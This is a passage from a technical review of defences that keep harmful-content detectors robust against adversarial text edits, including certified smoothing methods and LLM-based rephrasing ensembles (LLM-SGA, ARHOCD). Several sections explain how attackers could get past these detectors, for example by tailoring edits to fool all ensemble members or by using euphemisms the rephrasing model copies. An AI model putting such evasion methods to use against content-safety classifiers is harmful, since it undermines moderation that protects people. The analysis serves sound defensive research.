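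RanMASK's version is tighter because an attacker can only take away votes that were "harmful" to begin with. Let β be the share of "harmful" votes among the clean text's copies that show at least one of the words the attacker will alter. The attacker can remove at most β × Δ of the votes, so the condition becomes p − β × Δ > 0.5. This is valid, but β depends on which words the attacker alters, which the defender doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues estimated β for randomly chosen words, found it very close to p, and used p in its place, which changes the condition to p × (1 − Δ) > 0.5.

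But attackers don't choose words at random. Suppose the classifier labels 65% of the copies of a 20-word post "harmful", including all of the 20% that show the insult. RanMASK would certify the post against one altered word, since 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. If the attacker replaces the insult and the classifier then labels all those copies harmless, only 45% are still labeled "harmful", and the detector misses the post. RanMASK's radii are therefore estimates, and only the conservative condition gives a guarantee.

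The published radii also appear to be one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that at least half of the texts in AG News, a collection of short news items averaging 43 words, keep their label whichever five words someone changes. For the film-review sentences in SST-2, they report two words. They also report a radius of one for AG News with 40% of the words hidden. But a single altered word is then visible in 60% of the copies, so p × (1 − Δ) can't exceed 0.4, which is too low to guarantee that radius. Their published procedure increases the number of altered words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the previous one. The correct medians are probably four words for AG News and one for SST-2.

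Hiding more words increases the radius but lowers clean accuracy. On AG News, accuracy was 96% with 40% of the words hidden and 91% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, the detector did no better than guessing when 90% of the words were hidden, because a sentence's sentiment often depends on one or two words.

Harmful posts can have the same problem. If the classifier labels a copy "harmful" only when one particular insult is visible, that insult must be visible in more than half of the copies for the post to be flagged. But a certificate against one altered word requires that word to be hidden in more than half of them, so no masking rate can meet both conditions. A certificate would be wrong here anyway, because if an attacker replaces the insult with a harmless word, the verdict should change.

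RanMASK also helped against real attacks, which often changed more words than the certificates cover. On AG News, accuracy rose from 16% to 55% under TextFooler, and from 33% to 58% under the misspellings of DeepWordBug. Part of this gain came from voting, because these attacks rely on small changes in the detector's score, which a majority vote often hides. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the raw scores instead, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 43%. In a separate comparison with BERT, switching from voting to averaging lowered SAFER's accuracy from 79% to 26%. They recommend averaging when testing such a defence, so that the result doesn't depend on the attack getting stuck because the score changes are hidden.

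### Insertions, deletions and reordering

SAFER and RanMASK compare texts position by position. If someone inserts a word at the start of a post, every later word shifts by one position and counts as changed, so a single insertion can void the certificate.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to other edits by treating word order and word vectors separately, and it uses a different kind of random noise for each type of edit. The table gives certified accuracy with BERT at the lowest noise level.

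| Edit | Random noise | AG News | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | Swap words, favouring close synonyms | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Insertion | Shuffle the whole text and add noise to the vectors | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| Deletion | Shuffle the whole text and blank out words | 94.6% | 91.4% |

These high figures include texts certified at any radius, however small, and certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. The units of the radius also differ between types of edit. For synonyms, a radius of 200 in a 50-word text covers replacing every word with any of its four closest synonyms. For reordering, a radius of 100 covers moving the words by up to 100 places in total. For insertion, the certificate limits both this movement and the change in the vectors.

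Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) calculated in *CERT-ED* that these certificates don't cover even one arbitrary insertion, deletion or substitution in texts of more than two words. One likely reason is that inserting a word near the start moves all the later words, which uses up the permitted movement.

CERT-ED measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It deletes each word with a fixed probability δ instead of masking it, so texts of different lengths can produce the same copy. For example, "You are an idiot" and "You are really an idiot" can both become "You idiot".

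If the attacker has substituted r words, a copy loses all of them with probability δʳ, so at most 1 − δʳ of the votes can change. With two labels, the verdict is safe if p − (1 − δʳ) is above 0.5. Huang and colleagues proved that essentially the same condition covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions:

r = the largest whole number for which δʳ ≥ 1.5 − p

With 90% deletion and 95% of the votes, the radius is five words. A unanimous vote raises it only to six. The table shows the median radius with RoBERTa as the detector.

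| Data | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Radius as share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 5% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 1% |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 97.8% | 6 | 3% |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 2% |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 2% |

At least half of the spam and LUN texts reached the maximum radius for that deletion rate. But the maximum is only 2% to 3% of the words in an average text, a far smaller share than the attacks in the HateBench replication changed.

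A higher deletion rate allows a larger radius, and long texts can lose more words before the verdict becomes less reliable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the rate depend on length, so that copies of long texts keep about the same number of words regardless of the original length. The proof is more complicated because an attacker who inserts words also changes the deletion rate. The average radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, while clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

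AdaptDel also reports that the median certificate covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. That corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because in the CERT-ED results each additional edit multiplied the number of covered texts by a million or more. Most of the added texts would be nonsense that nobody would post. The gains on short reviews were also modest, because AdaptDel uses the old fixed rate for short texts. The same would apply to many social media posts, which are short.

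These guarantees apply to the whole voting system, not to the detector inside it. They hold only with high probability because the defender estimates the vote share from a sample of random edits. CERT-ED ran the detector 1,000 times per text for the verdict and another 4,000 times for a certificate with 95% confidence. Text-CRS used 100,000 runs for 99.9% confidence. So many runs would be expensive for a platform, although it could vote on every post and calculate certificates for only some of them.

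*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one run and gives a guarantee that holds with certainty. It limits how much each edit can change the output of a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT. However, the AdaptDel paper says this method has significantly lower accuracy and significantly smaller radii than smoothing.

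Researchers have also applied smoothing to other systems. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect systems that rank documents, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines masking with similar-word replacements to protect large language models.

### A constant verdict can still be wrong

Certified accuracy counts only correct verdicts, so measuring it requires labels, which a platform doesn't have for new posts. If a detector misses a coded threat and classifies 98% of its randomly edited copies as "harmless", the certificate guarantees that the detector will also miss the threat after small edits.

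Some small edits should change the verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that IMDb was difficult for CERT-ED partly because a single word such as "not" can reverse a review. If the detector gives the same verdict with and without that word, it is wrong about one version. Synonym lists reduce this risk by excluding most edits that change the meaning, but adding "not" counts as the same edit distance as adding "really".

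None of these experiments tested certificates on hate speech or threats. The closest material they tested was spam and unreliable news, but long articles contain many clues that survive random deletion, while a short abusive post may contain only one.

### Why free paraphrase escapes the proofs

The rephrased insult from the first section shows why a larger radius wouldn't help. Turning "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here" into "You aren't very bright, and we'd all be happier if you left" takes nine word edits. The original has nine words, so a radius of nine would also cover every other nine-word sentence, including friendly ones. A detector could be certified at that radius only if it classified them all the same way.

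A certificate for paraphrases would need a distance that is small between texts with the same meaning and large between texts with different meanings. There is no agreed measure of this kind. The AdaptDel paper acknowledges that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A distance between sentence vectors would be easy to calculate, but its mistakes, such as rating "like" and "hate" as close, would carry over into the proof.

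Smoothing also requires a limit on how much an attack can change the mix of random copies. For masking and deletion, simple counting gives that limit. A defender can instead average scores over rephrasings from a language model, as Chai and colleagues do, but nobody knows how to calculate such a limit for every wording an attacker might choose.

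## Rephrasing the input with a language model and averaging the scores

A defender can keep the structure of randomised smoothing but give up its guarantee and have a language model write the variants. Chai and colleagues call their version LLM-SGA, for "large language model-based sample generation and aggregation". It works with any harm detector. It needs no examples of attacks because it relies on the two invariances.

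### From one post to several scores

LLM-SGA has three steps:

1. A language model rephrases the post x₀ N times, which gives the texts x₁ to x_N.
2. The harm detector scores all N + 1 texts, including the post itself. Call the scores p₀ to p_N.
3. The defender averages the scores and flags the post if the average is above the threshold ε.

p̄ = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

In the first step, Chai and colleagues told the language model that the text may contain misspellings, swapped synonyms or rephrased sentences, and asked it for N new texts with the same meaning. They chose an open Llama model with eight billion parameters because many advanced models limit how they respond to harmful content. In one analysis, they generated five rephrasings per text.

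The table shows the method applied to the rephrased insult from the first section, with N = 3 and a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Post as submitted | You aren't very bright, and we'd all be happier if you left. | 0.23 |
| Rephrasing 1 | You're stupid, and we all want you gone. | 0.90 |
| Rephrasing 2 | You're not smart, and everyone would like you to leave. | 0.62 |
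| Rephrasing 3 | You're a bit slow, and we'd be glad to see you go. | 0.41 |
| Average | | 0.54 |

The detector misses the submitted post, but the average is above the threshold. The defender doesn't need to know whether anyone has edited the post. If someone has, the rephrasings should still mean the same as the clean text (Invariance 1), and the detector should give most of them high scores (Invariance 2). The attacker needed only one wording that the detector misses, but now most of the average comes from wordings the attacker didn't write.

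The example also shows how much the result depends on the language model. Without the blunt first rephrasing, the average would be 0.42 and the post would pass. A model that avoids insults would mostly produce rephrasings like the third. One that exaggerates could turn a tactless but harmless remark into abuse and cause a false alarm.

### How many rephrasings it takes

Suppose an edited post scores 0.05 and every rephrasing scores 0.80. With one rephrasing the average is 0.425, so the detector still misses the post. With two it is 0.55, and the detector catches it. More generally, if the rephrasings of a harmful post have an average score μ above the threshold, the defender needs

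N > (ε − p₀) / (μ − ε)

For a post that scores 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, this gives:

| Average score of the rephrasings | Rephrasings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.50 or lower | No number is enough |

The attacker can't bring the average down much further by lowering the score of the post itself. If five rephrasings average 0.80, even a post that scores 0 only lowers the overall average to 0.67.

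Averaging can also make the detector miss a post that it would otherwise have caught. The plain insult from the first section scored 0.91. If a cautious language model wrote five milder versions that averaged 0.35, the overall average would be 0.44, and the detector would miss the insult. Taking the highest score instead of the average would prevent this, as it does for purification, but would cause more false alarms as the number of rephrasings grew. If each of six versions of a harmless post had an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 26%.

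### A lower bound on the chance of a correct verdict

Chai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the chance that the verdict is correct. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any random quantity with a finite variance: the chance that the quantity lands at least δ away from its mean is at most its variance divided by δ². The argument runs as follows:

1. All N + 1 texts have the same meaning, so their scores have the same mean μ₀ and the same variance σ₀².
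2. If the scores are independent, their average also has the mean μ₀, but its variance is only σ₀²/(N + 1).
3. Let δ = |μ₀ − ε| be the distance from the mean score to the threshold. If μ₀ is on the correct side, the verdict can be wrong only when the average lands at least δ away from μ₀.
4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of that is at most σ₀²/((N + 1)δ²).

Therefore

P(correct verdict) ≥ 1 − σ₀² / ((N + 1)δ²)

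For example, suppose the wordings of a threat have a mean score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. Then σ₀² and δ² are both 0.04, and the bound is 1 − 1/(N + 1), which is 50% with one rephrasing, 80% with four and 95% with 19.

Unlike the certificates in the previous section, this bound can't confirm the verdict on a particular post. A platform can estimate the mean and variance from the scores of the rephrasings, but it can't tell whether the mean is on the correct side without knowing whether the post is harmful.

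### Where the bound's assumptions fail

The bound treats the submitted post as a random draw from all the texts with its meaning. An attacker submits it precisely because its score is unusually low. The defender can correct for this by treating p₀ as a fixed number and using μ and σ² for the rephrasings alone. For a harmful post, the same argument then gives

P(correct verdict) ≥ 1 − Nσ² / (N(μ − ε) − (ε − p₀))²

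provided that N is large enough for the expected average to exceed the threshold. Take the earlier post with a score of 0.05 and rephrasings that average 0.80, and let the standard deviation be 0.2. With two rephrasings, the published formula gives a bound of 85%, but the corrected one gives no guarantee at all. With five, the bounds are 93% and 82%, and with ten they are 96% and 94%. This mistake therefore matters less as N grows.

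Correlated scores are a more lasting problem. All the rephrasings come from one post and one language model, so they tend to share the same weaknesses. If the post contains a coded word that the model copies each time, the detector may give every version a low score. The prompt also requests all N texts in a single response, so each can depend on the ones before it. If any two scores have correlation r, the variance of the average is

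σ₀² × (1 + Nr) / (N + 1)

As N grows, this approaches rσ₀² instead of zero. The next table shows the lower bound for the threat with a mean score of 0.7, still treating the post as a random draw.

| Rephrasings | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 19 | 95% | 71% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited rephrasings can't raise the lower bound on the chance of a correct verdict above 50%. The actual chance may be higher, since Chebyshev's inequality gives a conservative bound, but extra rephrasings help much less than the published formula implies. Rephrasings that differ more from each other would help, as would detectors that make different mistakes.

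The bound also holds only if μ₀ is on the correct side of the threshold. Chai and colleagues justify this by assuming the detector does better than random guessing, which they consider reasonable given its good overall performance. But a detector can do well overall and still give low scores to most wordings of a particular message. This problem doesn't show up in the formula, because δ is the same whether the mean is above or below the threshold.

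Suppose the wordings of a hostile argument have a mean score of 0.4, again with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, a single wording has about a 31% chance of exceeding 0.5, while the average of 20 wordings has about a 1% chance. Averaging therefore makes the detector nearly certain to miss an argument it would sometimes have caught from a single wording. The same could happen to any post for which Invariance 2 fails, such as the bullying messages that BERT missed before any editing. Training a detector to match its average score over paraphrases can entrench errors in the same way.

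### Rumours under four attacks

Chai and colleagues tested the method on PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about breaking news. Journalists had labelled 37% of the tweets as rumours. They compared LLM-SGA with 13 other defences under four attacks, DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted, TREPAT and ExplainDrive, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table gives average attack success rates for some of the defences, and the last column shows each defence's highest rate across the four attacks.

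| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One detector (BERT)** | | | | | |
| None | 56.86% | 58.28% | 43.60% | 74.95% | 74.95% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 47.32% | 47.20% | 45.43% | 61.43% | 61.43% |
| Tamper detection, then restoration | 31.79% | 30.24% | 33.54% | 41.18% | 41.18% |
| Purification | 19.42% | 20.98% | 19.80% | 34.54% | 34.54% |
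| LLM-SGA | 16.02% | 16.36% | 23.34% | 31.91% | 31.91% |
| **Five detectors** | | | | | |
| Least uncertain detector decides | 17.07% | 15.96% | 24.43% | 21.86% | 24.43% |
| LLM-SGA | 12.08% | 15.22% | 14.95% | 19.68% | 19.68% |

LLM-SGA had the lowest worst case both with one detector and with five, though it hadn't trained on any of the four attacks. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds adversarial texts to the training data, used the first three attacks and still had a worst case of 63%.

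Most of the improvement comes from rewriting the text, though, not from averaging. Purification, which used the same Llama model to write a single replacement, reduced the worst case from 74.95% to 34.54%. LLM-SGA lowered it by only another 2.6 percentage points. Chai and colleagues removed the correct label from the prompt, which makes the comparison fairer to LLM-SGA than the original purification experiment would have been.

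SAFER, which combines the scores of copies with random synonym swaps, supports the same conclusion, with a worst case of 61.43%. Another defence hid random words, filled the gaps with BERT and averaged the scores, but its worst case was 73.81%, hardly better than no defence. Averaging seems to help little unless the variants remove whatever misled the detector.

With one detector, TREPAT attacks succeeded less often against purification (19.80%) than against LLM-SGA (23.34%). One possible reason is that TREPAT's edits already come from a language model's rewordings, so further rewordings may keep the same misleading phrases. With the original purification prompt, the model is instructed to write a sentence that the detector will classify correctly, which may lead to clearer wording. LLM-SGA also includes the attacked text in its average, whereas purification discards it. The experiment doesn't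 separate these explanations.

Adding four more detectors helped more than switching from purification to LLM-SGA. The larger version takes an unweighted average of the scores that BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT give each text. Its worst case was 12.2 points lower than with BERT alone. It also beat the best of the other five-detector methods, which uses the prediction of whichever detector is least uncertain, by 4.8 points. Under TFAdjusted, the two methods were nearly equal.

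The smaller differences deserve some caution. The gap between purification and LLM-SGA with one detector was statistically significant over the 20 runs, but the runs may have been small. The paper's after-attack accuracies on PHEME for LLM-SGA with BERT and for purification are all multiples of 0.05%, as they would be if each of the 20 runs used 100 tweets. A gap of 2.6 points would then be fewer than three tweets per run.

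PHEME may also be an easy test for rephrasing. Whether a tweet is a rumour depends on what it claims, so a milder tone needn't change the label. The dataset also covers only nine news events, and for some of them almost every tweet is a rumour, such as 229 of the 233 about a supposed Prince concert in Toronto. If tweets about the same event appeared in both the training and test data, the detector could often get the label right by recognising the event, which a faithful rephrasing would still mention.

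### Hate speech and extremist posts

Chai and colleagues ran the same test on ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments of which 44% are hate speech, and on 10,319 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, of which 12% are hateful. The table compares the worst-case success rates.

| Defence | PHEME | ETHOS | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 74.95% | 68.23% | 70.65% |
| Tamper detection, then restoration | 41.18% | 39.35% | 44.25% |
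| Purification | 34.54% | 39.99% | 44.83% |
| LLM-SGA with BERT | 31.91% | 34.06% | 41.96% |
| LLM-SGA with five detectors | 19.68% | 26.20% | 30.98% |

LLM-SGA still has the lowest worst case, but it helps less on hate speech than on rumours. With BERT alone, it lowered the worst case by 43 points on the rumour dataset PHEME, compared with 34 on ETHOS and 29 on Stormfront, which contain hate speech. Rephrasing that softens the text could explain part of the difference, since tone matters more for hate speech than for rumours.

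On Stormfront, LLM-SGA with BERT had the best result only under DeepWordBug. Purification was slightly better under TFAdjusted. ExplainDrive succeeded 38% of the time against a defence that detects and restores edited texts, compared with 41% against LLM-SGA. TREPAT succeeded 38% of the time against a method that pulls the vectors of synonyms together, compared with 42% against LLM-SGA. LLM-SGA's advantage is that its worst attack did less damage than the worst attack on each of the other methods, which is what Gen(D) measures.

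These success rates don't directly show how many harmful posts get through, which is all that matters to people trying to evade moderation. Chai and colleagues also test attacks that make harmless texts look harmful, and they average the success rates for the two classes. A rate of 32% could mean that 50% of the edited harmful texts passed and 14% of the edited harmless ones were flagged.

The reported accuracy and recall allow a rough estimate of the split. Let h be the share of harmful texts, r₁ the share of them that the detector catches, and r₀ the share of harmless texts that it correctly lets through. Then

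accuracy = h × r₁ + (1 − h) × r₀

average recall = (r₁ + r₀) / 2

On Stormfront under TREPAT, LLM-SGA with BERT had an accuracy of 82.0% and an average recall of 53.1%. Since 11.6% of the sentences are hateful, these figures imply that it caught only about 15% of the hateful sentences and correctly passed about 91% of the others. Under ExplainDrive, it caught about one hateful sentence in five. BERT missed some of these sentences even before the attack, but a platform using the defended detector would still fail to flag them.

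By the same estimate, tamper detection followed by restoration caught at least 26% of the hateful sentences under every attack. This was a better worst case than LLM-SGA's, even though the worst-case attack success rate was higher. LLM-SGA with BERT did much better on PHEME, where it caught about 60% of rumours under ExplainDrive, compared with about 6% for BERT without a defence.

These estimates assume that the attacked texts had the same share of harmful texts as the full dataset. They also assume that the reported recall is an average over both classes. The paper's formula defines recall for harmful texts only, but that definition doesn't fit the reported precision.

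The success rates and after-attack accuracies don't measure how LLM-SGA affects unedited posts in general. The success rates cover only attacked texts, and the accuracies add only the clean texts that the detector had already misclassified. Rephrasing could make the detector flag a harmless post or miss an openly hateful one that it used to classify correctly, without changing either measure.

### Whether the attacks targeted the defence

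Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the detector. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public. But their description suggests that they ran a weaker test. Each attack produces one set of adversarial texts from the test data, and they count the errors on that set. They state that every defence in their second experiment faced the same set of ExplainDrive texts.

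If the first experiment worked the same way, its attacks weren't designed to defeat LLM-SGA. They would have searched for a text that an ordinary detector misses, without checking whether the detector also misses rephrasings of that text. The worst case of 31.91% would then measure how well LLM-SGA undoes attacks on other detectors, and an attack designed to defeat LLM-SGA might succeed much more often.

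Such an attacker would keep an edit only if it lowered the average score over all the versions. A euphemism that the language model tends to copy could do this. Because LLM-SGA averages scores instead of taking a vote, anyone with access to the average could see small improvements. But random differences between the rephrasings would make the search less reliable, and the language model would have to write a new set for every attempt.

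### Rephrasing prompts to chatbots

Semantic smoothing applies the same idea to prompts for language models. A defender makes several versions of a prompt that should keep its meaning, then combines the results. *RigorLLM* (2024) describes a related moderation system that uses a language model to paraphrase or summarise each input. The system compares the vectors of the original and every new version with those of known harmful and harmless examples, uses a language model to classify each one, and combines all the predictions. A summary can remove irrelevant text around a harmful request, but it can also leave out the detail that makes the request harmful.

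## Weighting several detectors and several rephrasings

The five-detector version of LLM-SGA gives every score the same weight, even though some detectors and some rephrasings are more reliable than others. Chai and colleagues therefore built a version called ARHOCD (Adversarially Robust Harmful Online Content Detector), which learns how much weight to give each score and also trains the detectors on adversarial texts.

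### The score matrix

A language model rephrases the post N times, and M base detectors each score all N + 1 texts. The scores form a matrix with a row for each detector and a column for each text. If p_mn is detector m's score for text n, and w_mn is the weight of that score, the final score is

p̂ = Σ w_mn × p_mn

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The example below has two detectors and two rephrasings, and again uses the post "You aren't very bright, and we'd all be happier if you left". Detector A gives the post and the two milder rephrasings the same scores as in the previous section. All the scores are invented.

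| | Post | Rephrasing 1 | Rephrasing 2 | Variance across texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.0254 |
| Detector B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.0012 |
| Variance across detectors | 0.0210 | 0.0001 | 0.0072 | |

Detector A's average is 0.42, so it would miss the post on its own. With detector B included, the average of all six scores is 0.493, just below the threshold of 0.5. Different weights could change the verdict, but only because some of the scores are above 0.5. The final score always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the matrix, so if every detector scores every version below the threshold, no set of weights will flag the post.

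### Less weight for scores that vary

Chai and colleagues measure the accuracy of a score by its squared distance from the correct label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. For text n, let p̄_n be the detectors' average score and σ_n² the variance of their scores. The average error is then

e_n = σ_n² + (p̄_n − y)²

The second term is the squared bias, which measures how far the detectors as a group are from the truth. The submitted post in the example is harmful, so y is 1. The detectors' average error on it is 0.41, of which 0.02 is variance and 0.39 is squared bias.

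A platform can calculate the variance for a new post but not the bias, because it doesn't know y. Chai and colleagues argue that the expected bias is the same for every text in the matrix because they all mean the same thing. If so, texts on which the detectors disagree more should have larger errors and deserve less weight. They apply the same reasoning to the rows, so a detector whose scores vary a lot across rephrasings also gets less weight.

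The starting weights, or prior, follow from these variances:

ψ_n = exp(−α × σ_n²) for each text

ψ_m = exp(−β × σ_m²) for each detector

The constants α and β control how quickly weight falls as variance rises. The logarithm of each weight follows a bell curve centred on ψ_m + ψ_n, so the weight is always positive. A last step scales the weights to add up to 1.

If α and β are both 10, the typical weights in the example give detector B 55% of the total and detector A 45%. Among the three texts, the post gets 30%, the first rephrasing 36% and the second 34%. Detector A's score of 0.23 for the post therefore counts for 13% of the result, compared with 17% under equal weights. The final score rises from 0.493 to 0.508, and the platform flags the post.

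Chai and colleagues say that the exponential form strictly suppresses highly inaccurate scores, but its effect is limited. Both ψ values lie between 0 and 1, so the bell curves are centred between 0 and 2, and one typical weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times as large as another, however much the detectors disagree.

### Refining the weights with a network

The prior uses only variances, so Chai and colleagues refine it using posts with known labels. They want the posterior, which is the distribution of the weights given the prior and the labels. They can't calculate it exactly, so they use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for a good approximation.

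A neural network takes the score matrix and outputs a new centre φ_mn for the logarithm of each weight. It first summarises each row and column using self-attention, a mechanism that learns how strongly different parts of an input should influence one another. A final layer combines the summary of row m with that of column n. Training maximises

L = E[log p(y | P, W)] − Σ (φ_mn − ψ_mn)² / (2σ²)

Here P is the score matrix, W the weights and ψ_mn the sum ψ_m + ψ_n. The first term rewards weights that lead to the correct verdict. The second penalises weights that move away from the prior. Increasing σ², the variance of the bell curves, weakens this penalty and gives the labels more influence over the weights.

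In the paper's equations, the final layer is linear, so φ_mn is still the sum of a term for the detector and a term for the text. The network therefore can't lower the weight of one detector's score for one rephrasing without also lowering the weight of other scores from that detector or for that rephrasing. The paper nevertheless presents this layer as a way to model richer interactions than the prior can.

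The network also receives only the scores, not the texts. A harmless post that all the detectors classify correctly and a threat whose coded word they all miss could produce the same matrix, and the network would then treat them alike.

### When detectors agree on the wrong answer

Low variance is a good sign only if detectors tend to agree because they are right. An edit that fools all of them also produces low variance. Suppose two detectors each score a harmful post at 0.05. One scores its two rephrasings at 0.95 and 0.55, and the other at 0.55 and 0.95. The plain average is 0.52, which is enough to flag the post. With α = 10, the prior gives the post itself 41% of the weight because the detectors agree about it. This lowers the final score to 0.46, so the post passes. The network could learn to correct this, but the prior biases it toward the wrong weights.

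The argument for the prior doesn't cover such cases because it assumes equal bias across the columns. Attackers choose the submitted wording for its misleading scores, so it probably has a larger bias than the rephrasings. Two texts with the same expected average score can still have different expected squared biases, because the average may vary more for one text than for the other.

For the rows, Chai and colleagues checked whether the five detectors have the same average score across the test posts, and found no statistically significant differences. But this result doesn't show that their errors are similar. On a test set that is half harmful, a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong would both average 0.5.

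How often detectors fail together depends on how well attacks transfer from one model to another, and the evidence on transfer is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, misspellings aimed at one network severely reduced the accuracy of others. TextFooler's word swaps transferred less in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which took edited texts that had fooled one model and tested them on two others. Those models misclassified 10% to 25% of the texts from IMDb film reviews and 32% to 51% of those from SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

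Some of those errors are unrelated to the attack. For example, BERT misclassified 9.8% of the film reviews edited to fool a convolutional network and about 9% of unedited reviews. The two models that received transferred texts in this experiment had error rates of 15.1% and 9.8%. Chai and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that transfer is a serious threat to ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined), but they report the models' accuracies, 84.9% and 90.2%, as attack success rates. The experiment therefore supports using several detectors more than the paper suggests.

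That experiment combined quite different kinds of model, however. ARHOCD uses BERT and four related models, which may share more weaknesses.

An attacker can also look for weaknesses that detectors share. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes some word-swapping attacks as moderately transferable at best, but cites evidence that attacks transfer better if they evade several models at once. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found the same for text classifiers, and used a search algorithm to select a small group of models whose adversarial texts transfer strongly to other models. As *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) points out, adversarial texts may transfer better from some members of an ensemble than from others, so an attacker who finds the right member may be able to fool the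 whole ensemble by attacking that member alone.

### Training the detectors and the weights in turn

Different weights can't help when every score is wrong, so ARHOCD also tries to improve the scores themselves through adversarial training. Earlier ensembles used it only for the detectors. Chai and colleagues also train the weight network this way, and they alternate between the two:

1. Split the labelled posts into one set for the detectors and another for the weight network.
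2. Edit each post with one of three attacks, chosen at random (DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted or TREPAT), and add the results to the same set as the original.
3. Have the language model rephrase every text in both sets.
4. Hold the weight network fixed and train the detectors on the first set to make the weighted score match the label.
5. Hold the detectors fixed and train the weight network on the second set.
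6. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop improving.

The detectors and the weight network are trained on separate sets of posts because a detector that has memorised its training posts will score them almost perfectly. A weight network trained on the same posts would learn to favour that detector, even if others do better on new posts.

The detectors also train on the rephrasings, each with the label of its original text. This should help them handle the language model's style, since the same model rephrases posts after deployment. But if the model removes the hostility from a harmful post, the rephrasing is still labeled harmful, and the detectors may learn to flag harmless posts.

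### Known and new attacks on PHEME

In their second experiment, Chai and colleagues tested ARHOCD on the rumour dataset PHEME, again with 20 repetitions. ARHOCD had an F1 score of 84.85% and an attack success rate of 10.59% under the three attacks used in training. Under ExplainDrive, which was left out of training, the figures were 82.03% and 13.16%. Performance declined only modestly, but ExplainDrive is not a completely new kind of attack, because it edits words at several levels and training had already included misspellings, word swaps and rewordings.

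The competing defences used the same five detectors, and Chai and colleagues added whatever other steps those defences lacked. Under the known attacks, the best competitor was the enhanced version of purification. ARHOCD's F1 score was about 2.5 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 3.0%.

Under ExplainDrive, the paper's text names MRAT as the best competitor, with an attack success rate of 15.38%. MRAT trains on blends of clean and adversarial texts. But the results table lists a lower rate of 15.11% for ARText, an earlier ensemble with adversarial training. ARHOCD's lead is therefore at most 1.95 percentage points instead of 2.2. Its after-attack accuracy was 82.9%, only 0.9 points above MRAT's 82.0%.

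Even these small leads may come from ARHOCD's rephrasings rather than from the weights or the alternating training. ARHOCD used rephrasings from a language model, while MRAT and ARText, which had no method of their own for generating variants, were tested with SAFER's random synonym swaps. In the first experiment, SAFER had reduced attack success much less than LLM-SGA did.

### Where the gain comes from

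Chai and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of ARHOCD one at a time. These comparisons are more informative about the design because most of the system stays the same. The table shows percentages, and the single detector is the one with the highest F1 score.

| Version | F1, known attacks | F1, ExplainDrive | Attack success, known attacks | Attack success, ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
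| Full ARHOCD | 84.85 | 82.03 | 10.59 | 13.16 |
| One detector (RoBERTa) | 77.95 | 68.03 | 14.78 | 26.17 |
| No adversarial training | 80.25 | 77.55 | 13.64 | 16.80 |
| Adversarial training for the detectors only | 83.27 | 81.36 | 11.25 | 13.89 |
| Fixed weights | 83.56 | 80.35 | 11.83 | 14.80 |
| Learned weights, no variance prior | 83.91 | 80.84 | 11.24 | 14.21 |
| Variance prior, no learning | 84.09 | 81.14 | 11.29 | 14.04 |

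Using several detectors matters most. The full system gains 6.9 points of F1 over even RoBERTa alone under known attacks, and 14 under ExplainDrive. It gains 8.9 and 18.7 points over BERT alone.

These gains are also a rough indication of how often the detectors failed together. Under ExplainDrive, the five single-detector versions had an average accuracy of about 67%. If five such detectors made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 79% of the time. ARHOCD reached 82.9%. Averaging can beat a majority vote because confident scores count for more, so this doesn't prove that the errors were independent. But ARHOCD could hardly have done so well if the detectors had usually made the same mistakes. In a case study, Chai and colleagues also found that detectors with similar overall performance differed greatly on particular texts.

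That result applies to a fixed set of edited tweets. If an attacker kept only the edits that fooled all five detectors, the detectors' agreement on those texts would be misleading.

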